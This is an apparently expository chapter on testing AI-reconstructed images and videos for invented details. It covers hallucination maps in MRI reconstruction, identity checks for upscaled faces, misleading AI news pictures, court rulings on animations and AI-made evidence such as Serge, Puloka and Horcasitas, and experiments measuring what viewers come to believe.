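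PULSE's faces looked very good. Forty people rated them 3.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.74 for real high-resolution photographs. On an automatic measure of naturalness, the faces that PULSE enlarged from 16 by 16 pixels scored better than the real photographs. Every face in these comparisons passed the consistency test, but neither comparison tested whether the faces belonged to the right people.

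Menon and colleagues also noticed bias when they tried PULSE on photographs from outside their test set. They cite an analysis in which 72.6 percent of the faces StyleGAN generated were white and 10.1 percent were Black, and they suspect that PULSE inherited this imbalance. PULSE could therefore turn a blurred picture of a Black driver into a white face that still passes the check. Much better generators have since replaced StyleGAN, but they can't recover what the camera didn't record either.

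### Separating what was measured from what was supplied

Medical imaging has the most developed theory of this problem, because a scanner can save time by collecting only part of the usual data and letting software fill in the rest. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two earlier examples of errors. In one, the software added a fold to an image of a brain. In the other, it removed the evidence of a tear in the meniscus, a knee cartilage.

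Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split an image into a part that the measurements determine and a part that they cannot detect. Here is the split for the four small pixels, when the true values are 0, 0, 200 and 200 but the model draws the edge the wrong way round:

| | Pixel values | Part the camera measures | Part the camera can't detect |
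|---|---|---|---|
| True scene | 0, 0, 200, 200 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | −100, −100, +100, +100 |
| Reconstruction | 200, 200, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | +100, +100, −100, −100 |
| Error | +200, +200, −200, −200 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +200, +200, −200, −200 |

Bhadra and colleagues define a separate error map for each part, which they call a hallucination map. Anyone with the recording can compute the map for the measured part, but here it is blank. The map for the undetectable part shows the whole error, but computing it requires the true scene. It is useful for testing a method on known objects, but a doctor can't use it to check a new patient's scan.

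The map for the undetectable part also shows only what the model invented, not what it left out. A reconstruction with all four pixels at 100 would get a clean map even though it loses the edge completely, so a tester has to look for omissions separately.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, May 2026) works out how much one can say about a reconstruction without the true scene. An inverse problem is the task of working back from a recording to what caused it. One result limits what a consistent method can invent. If the camera's error is at most 3 units, a reconstruction that passes the test can differ from the recording by up to 3, and the recording can differ from the true average by up to 3, so an invented detail that changes the average by more than 6 would fail.

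No method can guarantee an error smaller than half the difference between two scenes that both fit the recording. Suppose the four pixels could be either 0, 0, 200, 200 or 200, 200, 0, 0. A method that blurs the picture by answering 100 for every pixel is off by 100 in either case, while one that draws a sharp edge risks a larger error because it is either exactly right or off by 200. *CHEM* (2025) cites a related result, that making restored images look better inevitably increases their uncertainty.

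Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to enlarge blurred handwritten digits, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. The network trained on images without noise restored even the omitted digits. A network trained with noise turned a blurred 4 into a 9, and the 9 passed the consistency test. The noise had made the blurred 4 and the blurred 9 indistinguishable, so the network produced the digit that was in its training set.

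Their experiment with brain scans involved a more serious omission. They took a cyst from one scan, kept only the part that a much faster scan would not detect, and pasted it into another scan. The result looked realistic, but the cyst disappeared when a network reconstructed the image from the faster scan's data. When they tried this with a mass from another scan, the mass changed considerably, because the faster scan would have detected part of it.

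A tester can check a doubtful detail by making a version of the picture with the detail added or removed, keeping only the changes that would leave the recording the same. If this version still looks realistic, the recording can't show whether the detail was there. In satellite pictures, for example, Iagaru and colleagues found that the recording couldn't show whether some buildings were in good condition, but could confirm that a group of houses existed.

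The procedure requires an exact and fairly simple mathematical description of the camera. The tester could only approximate this description for the shop's recording, because the camera may have sharpened and compressed it in unknown ways.

### Generating many versions

To measure spread, the tester has the system reconstruct the same recording many times from different random starting points, discards any version that fails the consistency test, and marks where the rest disagree. If 60 of 100 portraits show the driver with glasses and 40 without, the recording doesn't establish whether the driver wore glasses, so a single portrait with glasses would include a detail the recording doesn't support.

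The 60 percent depends partly on how common glasses were in the training pictures, so it is not the probability that the driver wore them. Even when all 100 portraits agree, they can be wrong. If hardly any of the training pictures showed a scar, every portrait might leave out the driver's scar.

A wrong reconstruction can be stable. Iagaru and colleagues shrank the false 9 again, added random noise in 50 different ways and had the network restore each result. Every restoration was closer to the false 9 than to the true 4.

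They also proved that if a consistent method's versions differ from one another by less than half the range that the recording allows, the method will show a false detail for at least one scene that fits the recording. In practice, testers rarely know that range. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 images of brain slices for two that the faster scan could not distinguish, and found none. The pasted cyst suggests that such pairs do exist among patients outside the collection.

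### Hiding part of the evidence

When there is no original to compare a reconstruction with, a tester can test the system on complete recordings instead. The tester hides part of a recording, has the system reconstruct it, and compares the result with the hidden part. The hidden part must not have been in the system's training data.

Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration did this with brain scans in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026). They kept a third of the data from four scans and had a U-Net, a common image-processing neural network, restore the images. Their software divided the images into 196 patches and compared each with the complete scan, focusing on medium-sized details. It flagged 43 patches as possible hallucinations. When a standard method without a neural network restored the images from the same third of the data,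 the software flagged 60 patches, compared with only 2 when the method had nearly all the data. The U-Net therefore made up for some of the missing data, but far from all of it. When the researchers reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer, they found some anomaly in nearly all of them.

Standard similarity scores can miss invented details. Kc and colleagues also compared two networks that enlarge CT scans. The more advanced network did better on the usual measures of similarity to the original, but the software flagged 901 of its 12,032 patches, compared with 787 for the other network. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms. *HalluGen* (2025) found that standard scores were higher for images with invented details than for slightly blurred but correct ones. A small error may barely change the score for a whole image, just as a wrong digit may barely change the score for an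 infographic, so the tester should compare the hidden part region by region.

A held-out test can also overstate a method's accuracy if its cases are easier than the real one. Bhadra and colleagues trained a U-Net on scans of adult brains and tested it on other adults and on children, whose scans also came from different machines. In the regions their maps flagged, the typical similarity to the true image was 0.84 for adults and 0.75 for children, where 1 is perfect. A method that had learned nothing from other scans scored 0.73 and 0.76. Testing only on adult scans would have made the U-Net look clearly better. Similarly, testing a method on well-lit portraits would give little evidence of how well it reconstructs a driver's face at night.

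A second recording of the same event can sometimes serve as the held-out evidence. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, software used with faster MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, but new artifacts appeared in 84.8 percent of the accelerated sequences. In two patients, the artifacts could have been mistaken for signs of disease, but other scans from the same examinations showed no lesions there. For the crash, a witness's phone might contain a clearer picture of the car, and the tester could withhold that picture until the reconstruction is finished.

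Even a perfect score on hidden evidence covers only the kinds of detail that somebody recorded. Researchers also have no agreed way to report the results. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) calls for standard protocols for identifying and measuring hallucinations. Without them, hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare.

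### Checking a face's identity

A restored face can look realistic, match the blur and belong to somebody else. An identity test uses a face-recognition model, which turns each face into a list of numbers so that pictures of the same person get similar lists. The test applies it to people whose faces are known:

1. Shrink sharp photographs of these people to the size and quality of the blurred picture.
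2. Have the system restore them.
3. Compare each restored face with a different photograph of the same person, and with photographs of other people of similar age, sex and appearance.
4. Report how often the right person is the closest match.

The lookalikes matter because a restored face with a gray beard will easily match its owner better than it matches a random stranger. The tester should also report results separately for different groups of people, since both the restoring system and the recognition model may work better for some than for others.

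A good score measures the system's general performance, so it doesn't establish that this driver's portrait is right. The recognition model may also ignore a bruise or closed eyes, either of which could matter in a crash. If someone gave the system a suspect's photograph as a guide, the portrait would probably resemble the suspect no matter who was driving. Searching a police database with the portrait would be just as misleading, because it would find people who resemble the system's guess.

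### Pictures of news events

In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of a recovered stolen bass guitar. According to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), a staff member had used AI to improve the picture because the bass looked too blurry in the original. The tool put the logo of Squier, a budget brand, on a Fender that the police had valued at NZ$4,299, and one commenter insisted that it was worth only $600. The wrong logo might well have passed a consistency test, since a few blurred pixels could fit either name, but the manager of the music store in the photograph knew which bass it was.

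Pictures of people can be harder to check, especially when an AI system has generated them entirely. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (August 2026) reported on AI-generated portraits that supposedly showed two officers who had died near Middlesbrough, England. The right check is to compare the portraits with authentic photographs of the officers to see whether they show the same people.

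A reconstruction can also change who did something while keeping the scene accurate. In *FAKE Video Shows Woman Shooting Robbers From Her Car* (2026), Lead Stories concluded that a popular clip was apparently a digital recreation of a 2021 road-rage shooting in Florida. The scene was essentially the same, but the clip showed a woman firing, and the real shooter was a man. A tester who compared only the cars and the setting with the original would have missed the most important change.

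Some reconstructions have no record to check against. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) examined an AI-made picture of two elderly people in their underwear near masked rioters. The picture illustrated an incident that nobody had confirmed. There is no recording to recompute or hide and there are no known people to identify, so the only reference fact is that nobody knows whether the incident happened. The picture fails because it presents the incident as a fact.

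### Recording the reasons and marking the guesses

Archaeologists have the same problem when they reconstruct a building from its foundations. The London Charter (2009), a set of principles for computer-made pictures and models of cultural heritage, allows uncertain details. Under its *Principle 4*, the makers should state whether a visual shows what exists today, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothesis, and how uncertain it is. They should also list their sources and record the decisions that led from the sources to the picture.

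Such a record of people's reasoning is called paradata in the London Charter's *Glossary*. It should include which guesses depend on others. If someone changes the height of a door, for example, the frame has to change too. For a 3D scene of the crash, the record might begin like this:

| Element | Status | Basis | How to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skid marks | Measured | Police survey | Solid |
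| Car's speed | Inferred | Length of the skid marks and an assumed grip of the road | A range, such as 40–50 km/h |
| Car's position one second before braking | Inferred | Depends on the speed | Translucent, with the range of possible positions |
| Color of the traffic light | Disputed | One witness | Two versions side by side |
| Driver's face | Unknown | Blurred recording | Blank |

Using AI makes it harder to record the reasons behind a reconstruction. An archaeologist who gives a Roman villa a tiled roof can point to broken tiles in the soil, but an image generator produces the roof without any explanation. If someone later asks a chatbot why the roof is tiled, it may invent the answer too. The makers can still record the prompt, the sources, the model version, how many images they generated and why they chose this one. They should then mark every detail the sources don't support as a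 guess.

Color and opacity are common ways to mark such guesses. *The Junction of Immersive Analytics and Virtual Reconstructions* (2025), a case study of the mausoleum of the Roman emperor Maxentius, describes using them to show how certain each part of a building is, which period it belongs to, or where the information about it came from.

The marking helps only if viewers notice and understand it. Someone might take a translucent wall for glass, or assume that a pale color is the original paint. When Correll and colleagues tried visual warnings on charts with cut axes, the warnings did not reliably help. A tester can show the scene to a few people who haven't seen the record and ask them to point out which parts are guesses. The marking should also be in the picture itself, because a caption is easily lost when somebody reposts a screenshot.

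## What courts require of animations and AI-made reconstructions

Lawyers were showing juries reconstructions of unfilmed events long before AI systems could make them, so courts have had decades to decide when to allow them. In the United States, admissibility depends largely on whether the reconstruction illustrates what a witness believes or presents what a computer calculated.

### Animations and simulations

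Suppose an engineer investigates a fatal crash. She measures skid marks 12 meters long, works out that the car was going 12 meters per second when the driver braked, and has an artist draw the car braking from that speed. The result is an animation, because it illustrates an opinion she had already formed. If she instead enters the length of the marks, the weight of the car and the grip of the road into a program that calculates how the car moved, the result is a simulation.

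Courts treat animations and simulations differently, even if the two videos look exactly alike. With an animation, the other side's lawyer can question the engineer about the opinion behind it. With a simulation, part of the conclusion comes from the program, so the side offering it has to show that the program's method is scientifically reliable. Some states use the Frye test, from a 1923 case, under which scientists in the field must generally accept the method. In federal courts, the judge must decide under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether an expert used enough data and a reliable method, and applied the method properly.

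The opinion that an animation illustrates has to pass such a test, though the animation itself does not. If the engineer's method of calculating speed from skid marks were unsound, the judge could exclude her testimony, and the animation would then have no opinion to illustrate.

### A murder in fifteen seconds

In 2006, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court set out its rules for animations in a murder case, *Commonwealth v. Serge*. FindLaw reproduces the opinions. Michael Serge, a former lieutenant of detectives, shot his wife, Jennifer, three times in their home in January 2001. He said she had attacked him with a knife, or alternatively that he had been too drunk to form an intent to kill. Prosecutors said he had staged the scene by putting a knife on the floor and moving her body close to it.

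The prosecution showed the jury a 15-second animation in which Serge's first shot hit his wife in the lower back and a later one hit her heart while she was kneeling in the living room. The animation traced the path of each bullet, and a knife appeared only in the last scene. The animator, Randy Matzkanin, worked from police measurements and the opinions of two experts, a pathologist and a state trooper who reconstructed crime scenes. He sent drafts back for comment and revised them many times over almost eleven months, until the animation matched the experts' opinions. The jury convicted Serge of first-degree murder, and he received a life sentence.

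Serge appealed, arguing that the jury should not have seen the animation. The Supreme Court disagreed, and held that a judge may admit an animation if it meets three conditions:

1. It is authentic, which means that testimony supports treating it as a fair and accurate representation of the evidence it is supposed to portray.
2. It is relevant to a fact that matters in the case.
3. Its value as evidence is not outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury.

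On the first condition, Serge said that no evidence supported several details, including his wife's kneeling position, his two-handed grip on the gun, his combat-style crouch and the knife. The court could point to specific testimony for some of these. The pathologist had concluded that she was kneeling, partly from the paths of the bullets and partly from a scrape on her cheek, which fitted a fall onto her glasses from about 18 to 24 inches. The knife reflected the prosecution's theory that Serge had planted it after the shooting.

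For the grip and the crouch, the majority relied on Matzkanin's general testimony that the poses stayed within the experts' findings. They reasoned that no reconstruction can recover every pose exactly. They acknowledged that the defense had exposed details that were unfounded or "an arbitrary choice where the data was unknown", but considered this a matter for cross-examination, which could lead jurors to trust the animation less, and not a reason to exclude it.

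A tester should be stricter than that. A two-handed grip and a combat crouch make a shooting look deliberate, and the jury had to decide whether it was. On a list of reference facts, the shooter's stance would be a critical unknown unless an expert had testified to it. The animator could have shown the bullets' paths without the shooter's body.

The animation passed the third condition largely because it was plain. It had no sound, facial expressions, lifelike movements or blood, and no transitions between scenes that might suggest a story. The majority found that any prejudice came from the act of murder itself rather than from the way the animation showed it.

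However, the court held that making an expert more convincing was not a reason to exclude an animation. Its test was therefore closer to one of faithfulness than of persuasiveness, although it measured faithfulness against the experts' opinions. The court cited a 1999 study in which animation had a negligible effect on jurors when it showed them nothing new. Other experiments with mock jurors have found larger effects in some cases.

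### What the jurors heard first

Before the jurors saw the animation, the trial judge told them that the computer had illustrated an opinion and had not calculated anything. He compared the animation to a witness who sketches a series of drawings and fans the pages to make them move. He warned the jurors not to "confuse art with reality", and said that the animation was only as good as the testimony, data and assumptions behind it. He told them they could accept or reject all or part of the animation. He gave similar instructions before they deliberated.

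The Supreme Court's majority recommended such instructions but did not require them. Chief Justice Cappy, who agreed with the result, wanted them in every case. He also wanted prosecutors to ask for permission before trial, so the judge could watch the animation and hear from its makers. The majority recommended this too, but allowed later requests because a surprising witness might create a need for an animation during trial.

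The majority thought thorough instructions would remove the danger of jurors accepting an animation as fact, but cited no experiment showing that they would. Correll and colleagues found that warnings on charts with truncated axes did not reliably help, but those warnings were small visual marks rather than spoken instructions from a judge. It is therefore still unknown whether the instructions in Serge's case worked.

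In a 2006 footnote, the majority wrote that instructions could remind jurors that an animation shows one side's testimony and is "not a product of neutral infallible artificial intelligence". The phrase was a figure of speech then, but a judge might now need to give the same warning about a video that an AI system actually made.

### The cost of a rival animation

The animation cost between $10,000 and $20,000, while Serge's entire publicly funded defense budget was $10,000. He argued that it was unfair for the prosecution to use a kind of evidence he couldn't afford to answer. The court held that he had raised this too late, but four justices discussed it in their opinions anyway, and they disagreed.

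The majority saw no general duty to pay for a defendant's animation. But they thought a trial judge should consider the two sides' difference in resources when weighing prejudice, and could exclude the prosecution's animation or provide money if the defendant had no fair way to examine it. Cappy expected judges to have to provide money in many cases.

Justice Castille went further and doubted that the animation had been worth the cost, since testimony and diagrams could have given jurors the same picture. He wrote that an animation is not neutral just because a computer drew it, and that this one had been revised until the prosecution's witnesses were satisfied. He suggested that it might be wisest to exclude an animation whenever the defense couldn't obtain an equivalent one. Justice Eakin thought the whole discussion was dangerous. In his view, admissibility depends on relevance, and a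 defendant who needs an expert or an animation can ask the court for one under existing rules.

The majority also predicted that animations would get cheaper. Video generators have made the pictures cheaper, but a defendant in Serge's position would still need an expert, such as a pathologist who has examined the wounds, because an animation has to illustrate an opinion that someone can defend under questioning. A cheap rival video also wouldn't help the defendant much in finding a mistake in the prosecution's version. Castille's worry about unequal resources therefore still applies, though more to checking animations than to making them.

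### An animation that did not match the evidence

Most states that had considered animations by 2006 had admitted them, but courts have excluded some. In *Clark v. Cantrell* (2000), a car accident case, South Carolina's Supreme Court applied a test much like Pennsylvania's. It accepted that animations could be admissible, but upheld the trial judge's exclusion of this one because it did not fairly and accurately represent the evidence.

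A tester can apply the same standard by using the testimony as the reference facts. Suppose the engineer testifies that the driver took one second to react, so the car traveled 12 meters before the brakes came on. If the animation shows the brake lights coming on as soon as the child steps out, it contradicts her testimony, even if every other detail is right. The tester can compare the testimony with the frames event by event, as with any explanatory animation. The engineer's memory of the animation is not a reliable check, because a one-second difference is easy to miss at normal speed.

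The source of each movement in an animation matters as much as how well the animation matches the evidence. The Pennsylvania court's majority quoted a New Mexico court that had called the computer "no more or less than a drafting device" when an expert reaches an opinion without it. That description covers only what the expert concluded independently. If the engineer had no view on where the child was looking, a drawing of the child's face doesn't illustrate her opinion, whatever software produced it.

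### Faithful testimony, faithful pictures

A "fair and accurate" animation is one that agrees with the testimony. Despite what the phrase suggests, the animation may not show what happened, because the testimony may be wrong.

The engineer calculated the car's speed from its skid marks. If a car slows steadily at a rate *a* over a distance *d* until it stops, its initial speed was √(2*ad*). She assumed that the road let the car slow by 6 meters per second every second, so skid marks of 12 meters gave her √(2 × 6 × 12) = 12 meters per second, or about 43 km/h. If the road was drier than she thought and the car slowed by 8 meters per second every second, its true speed was √(2 × 8 × 12) = 13.9 meters per second, or about 50 km/h. An animation at 43 km/h would then represent her testimony perfectly but show the car going too slowly. On a street with a limit of 45 km/h, it would show a speeding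 driver as being under the limit.

Two contradictory animations can pass the test in the same trial. If Serge had found an expert to support his account, he might have shown the jury an animation of his wife coming at him with a knife. Each side's animation could have matched its own testimony, but at most one could have matched what happened in the living room. The majority stated that an animation need not represent both sides' theories.

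A judge who watches a reconstruction may also reject the account behind it. Newsday describes a Florida case in which a defendant said he had waved a loaded gun at wedding guests in self-defense. The judge watched a virtual-reality reconstruction meant to show the defendant's point of view, then rejected the self-defense claim. The reconstruction could have matched the defendant's account perfectly even if the account was false.

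A judge who admits an animation has decided that it has enough support for jurors to see it, and leaves them to decide whether to believe it. Testers should therefore not treat admission as proof that the animation is accurate. A full check compares the pictures with the testimony, and the testimony with the physical evidence.

### Details that no witness supplied

A video made by a generative model does not fit easily into either category. The details that the model invents illustrate nobody's opinion. Nor do they come from a calculation about this particular crash, which an expert could explain and repeat. A short prompt about a car braking for a child might produce a video like this:

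| Detail in the video | Where it came from | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes from 12 meters per second | The engineer's opinion, stated in the prompt | The engineer, once someone has measured the speed in the video |
| The child steps out from the left | An eyewitness, quoted in the prompt | The eyewitness |
| The road is wet | The model | Possibly a police officer or a weather record |
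| The child does not look | The model | Nobody |
| The driver is looking down | The model | Nobody |

The details in the last two rows could determine who was to blame. Artists also add details, such as the disputed grip and crouch in Serge's case, but Matzkanin could explain how he had chosen his poses. Someone using a video generator may not notice that it has added any details.

A witness's approval of the finished video covers only what the witness knows. The engineer can confirm the speed but not where the driver was looking. It would be safer to remove details that no witness can confirm, for example by using plain figures without faces, as in the Serge animation. The Pennsylvania court viewed that animation's lack of features such as facial expressions and lifelike movement favorably, but generated videos tend to include them. As with charts, each correction also requires a new check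 of the whole video.

A Washington trial court ruled on a related problem in *State v. Puloka* (2024). Joshua Puloka, charged with murder after a shooting outside a bar, claimed self-defense. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that a videographer had sharpened with commercial AI software. An analyst for the prosecution testified that the sharpened version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that the software had added and removed visual information. The videographer did not know what videos the software's developers had used to train it.

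The judge applied the Frye test and excluded the sharpened video, finding that forensic video analysts did not generally accept this kind of enhancement. He was also concerned it would confuse the issues, muddle the eyewitnesses' testimony and lead to a trial within the trial about how the software worked. Nobody in court could explain why the AI software gave a particular pixel its color. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but an analyst can state the formula that produced them and repeat the calculation.

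The test was harder to pass because Puloka's lawyers wanted jurors to use the sharpened video to see what had happened, not just to follow a witness's account. Excluding it deprived the jury of little recorded information, because the original was still available. The trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and a method that analysts had properly tested might have a better chance of being admitted.

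### A dead man's imagined words

On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals ruled on a reconstruction of a person in *State v. Horcasitas*. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At his sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played an AI-made video in which Pelkey seemed to speak to the court and forgive his killer. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words and said she wanted to sway the judge.

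The video disclosed its use of AI at the start, when the figure introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" that used his picture and voice profile, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025). The video also included real clips of Pelkey and, as ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports, a photo he had taken of himself with an aging filter.

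Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "I loved that AI." He added that Pelkey's forgiveness seemed genuine and reflected the character that others had described. He then imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for 9 years and the defense for 7.

Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so on appeal he had to show a fundamental error, which is harder than showing an ordinary one. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to the sister and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. The words also fitted a statement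 Pelkey had written, which his brother had read to the court.

The appeals court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* quotes the judges' finding that the depiction of Pelkey and his thoughts was "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". The judges compared the video with evidence from an earlier Arizona case, where a sentencing judge saw photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to the limit of what was allowed, but unlike the AI video, they recorded a real moment.

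The phrase "undue emotional weight" comes from Horcasitas's argument, although Gault's headline attributes it to the court. According to Brown (2026) in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, the court found the video unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. This finding is about faithfulness, since a true recording of Pelkey forgiving his killer could have been even more moving but would not have had this fault.

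The finding also explains why the disclosure didn't help. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the appeals court wrote. The video opened with a notice that AI had recreated Pelkey's face and voice, but the AI figure then called the video "a true representation" of who he was. Viewers could know that the face was artificial and still take the forgiveness as Pelkey's own, as the sentencing judge seems to have done.

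A tester would reach a similar result by checking the video in parts. The real clips are records, and the court accepted them. The aged photo is a guess about Pelkey's appearance. The speech makes an unsupported claim, because nobody knows what he would have said to the man who killed him. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same words herself at the new sentencing. If she presents them as what she believes her brother would have said, she can support that claim, so the same words can pass or fail depending on who appears to be speaking.

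The court concluded that the video had played a role in the sentence and that the judge's reliance on it had made the hearing fundamentally unfair, but it did not determine how much the video had affected the sentence. The direction of the effect isn't obvious either, since the figure in the video offered forgiveness and the judge imposed a longer sentence than the prosecution had requested. Wales says the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks quoted in the ruling refer to it several times.

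Before the ruling, informed people disagreed about such videos. Gary Marchant, a law professor on an Arizona Supreme Court committee that studies AI in the courts, told a local broadcaster that the value of this one outweighed its prejudicial effect, though he could imagine others that would be very prejudicial. The ruling covers only a statement to a judge at sentencing, and no jury saw the video. Judges outside Arizona may find the reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

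### Federal rules for aids and for machines

Since December 2024, federal courts have had a rule, Rule 107, for illustrative aids, which help people follow evidence or an argument but are not evidence themselves. A judge may allow an aid unless dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its usefulness. Jurors may not take the aid into deliberations unless all the parties agree or the judge finds a good reason. The aid must also go into the court's record where practicable.

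The word "substantially" favors the side that offers the aid. Pennsylvania's rule, as the court quoted it in Serge's case, lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger outweighs the evidence's value, even if not substantially. The requirement to keep a record helps testers, who need the version that jurors saw rather than an earlier or later draft.

The requirements for a picture can depend on how a lawyer uses it. The city's bar chart could be an illustrative aid if the annual totals were already in evidence. But if a lawyer offered the same chart to prove what thousands of crash reports contain, it would be evidence, and a different rule, Rule 1006, would apply.

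Rule 107 does not deal specifically with AI, but a federal committee proposed Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence "offered without an expert witness", as quoted in Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*. Such evidence would have to meet the same Rule 702 requirements as if a human expert had presented it. For example, a lawyer could not avoid questions about a crash simulation by playing it without calling an engineer. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

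The proposal would not cover all visuals. Puloka's lawyers called a witness about the software, so a case like his would fall under the existing rule on experts instead. Horcasitas's case concerned sentencing, where most of the federal rules of evidence do not apply. A lawyer who called a generated video an illustrative aid could also argue that it was not evidence and that only Rule 107 applied. The judge would then have to ask which witness's account the video illustrated and whether it contained anything the witness had not said.

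Critics mostly objected to the proposal's scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the term "machine-generated evidence" was so vague that, taken literally, it covered a computer printout. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, pointed out that the committee's list of simple instruments included a mercury thermometer, which does not generate anything by machine, and that a Google Maps search result is very different from a thermometer. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2026) wanted the committee to pause and consider how the rule would affect decisions about life and liberty.

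The proposal has since stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. On May 7, 2026, the committee declined to advance the rule. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in early June the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study, along with the separate problem of deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version would take effect for more than three years. Later in the year, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

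The delay is partly due to disagreement over whether courts need a new rule. Williams, who wrote the Proskauer article, reports that the US Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. Puloka's case partly supports that view, because the judge used a test from 1923 to exclude the sharpened video. But the defense called the witness in that case, and the prosecution had an analyst who could explain what the software had done to the picture. A defendant without an expert might not know which details to challenge.

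For now, federal judges have to decide case by case under the existing rules. Williams advises lawyers who use AI-based evidence to prepare material showing how it was validated and how it works. For a generated reconstruction, that would include every draft and a record of sources and guesses like the one the London Charter recommends.

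## Testing what viewers come to believe

An AI-made visual can match every reference fact and still leave people with false beliefs. In *Reasoning Affordances with Tables and Bar Charts*, Xiong, Lee-Robbins and colleagues asked people whether banning concealed handguns in public seemed to reduce crime. Crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75. It rose in 107 of the cities without a ban and fell in 21. Crime therefore fell in 25 percent of the cities with a ban and 16 percent of the others, which favors the ban. Someone who notices mainly that 223 is the largest number may conclude the opposite. People answered correctly more often with a table than with an accurate bar chart of the same numbers.

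A distorted chart can mislead people even when it contains the right data. *CHARTOM* (Bharti, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) includes 56 manipulated charts, designed so that a careful reader could recover the correct values from every one. When 68 university students answered questions about the charts, turning the vertical axis of a line chart upside down raised the share of wrong answers from 3 to 83 percent. Testers have to ask people to find this effect, because software that reads charts perfectly would not reveal it.

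### Running the test

A viewer test has five steps:

1. Write the questions from the list of reference facts, including its unknowns and unsupported claims.
2. Ask participants these questions before they see anything, along with a question about their attitude to the subject.
3. Assign each participant at random to see the AI visual, a plain accurate visual or a table of the same facts.
4. Take the visual away, ask the questions again, and have participants rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.
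5. Compare the answers with the reference facts.

For the city's chart, the tester could ask viewers by what percentage road deaths fell between 2021 and 2025 (12 percent) and whether the figures show that the new speed limit reduced deaths (they can't show whether it did). A third question, about how strongly viewers support the lower limit, has no right answer and measures their attitude.

The wording of a question can suggest an answer. "How many lives did the new limit save?" implies that it saved some. An option such as "the figures can't show this" can also give the answer away if it appears only where it is correct. CALVI, a test of how well people handle misleading charts, avoids this by also offering a similar option on questions that the chart does answer.

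If the visual stays on the screen, participants can look up the answers, so the test measures how well they can read it. Removing the visual before asking the questions comes closer to measuring what they will believe when they next talk about road deaths, although the result also depends on their memory.

### Three measures

Suppose the test gives these invented results. The infographic is the one with the cut axis and the arrow. The plain chart has a note about what the totals can't show, and the same note appears under the table.

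| | Table | Plain chart | Infographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the fall in deaths (truth: 12%) | 13% | 14% | 30% |
| Belief error, in percentage points | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Support for the lower limit before, out of 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Support for the lower limit afterwards | 52 | 53 | 61 |
| Share who say the figures show the limit worked | 30% | 35% | 70% |
| Average confidence of those people, out of 100 | 55 | 58 | 80 |

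Belief error is the average distance between people's estimates and the truth, whether they guessed too high or too low:

belief error = sum of |estimate − true value| ÷ number of viewers

The average estimate can hide large errors. If half of the people with the table had said 1 percent and the other half 25 percent, their average would still be 13 percent, which is almost exactly right, but the belief error would be 12 points.

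Excess attitude shift is the change in attitude that the AI visual produces beyond the change that the plain one produces:

excess attitude shift = (after − before, AI visual) − (after − before, plain visual)

The excess shift here is (61 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 8 points. The plain chart's shift is subtracted because accurate facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. That 3-point shift may be reasonable, while the other 8 points come from the way the infographic presents the same totals. An excess shift is a bad sign when it occurs alongside a large belief error. It doesn't prove on its own that the infographic is false, since a clearer or more vivid picture could also move people further.

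Confidence in wrong answers covers only the people who got a question wrong:

confidence in wrong answers = sum of their confidence ratings ÷ number of wrong answers

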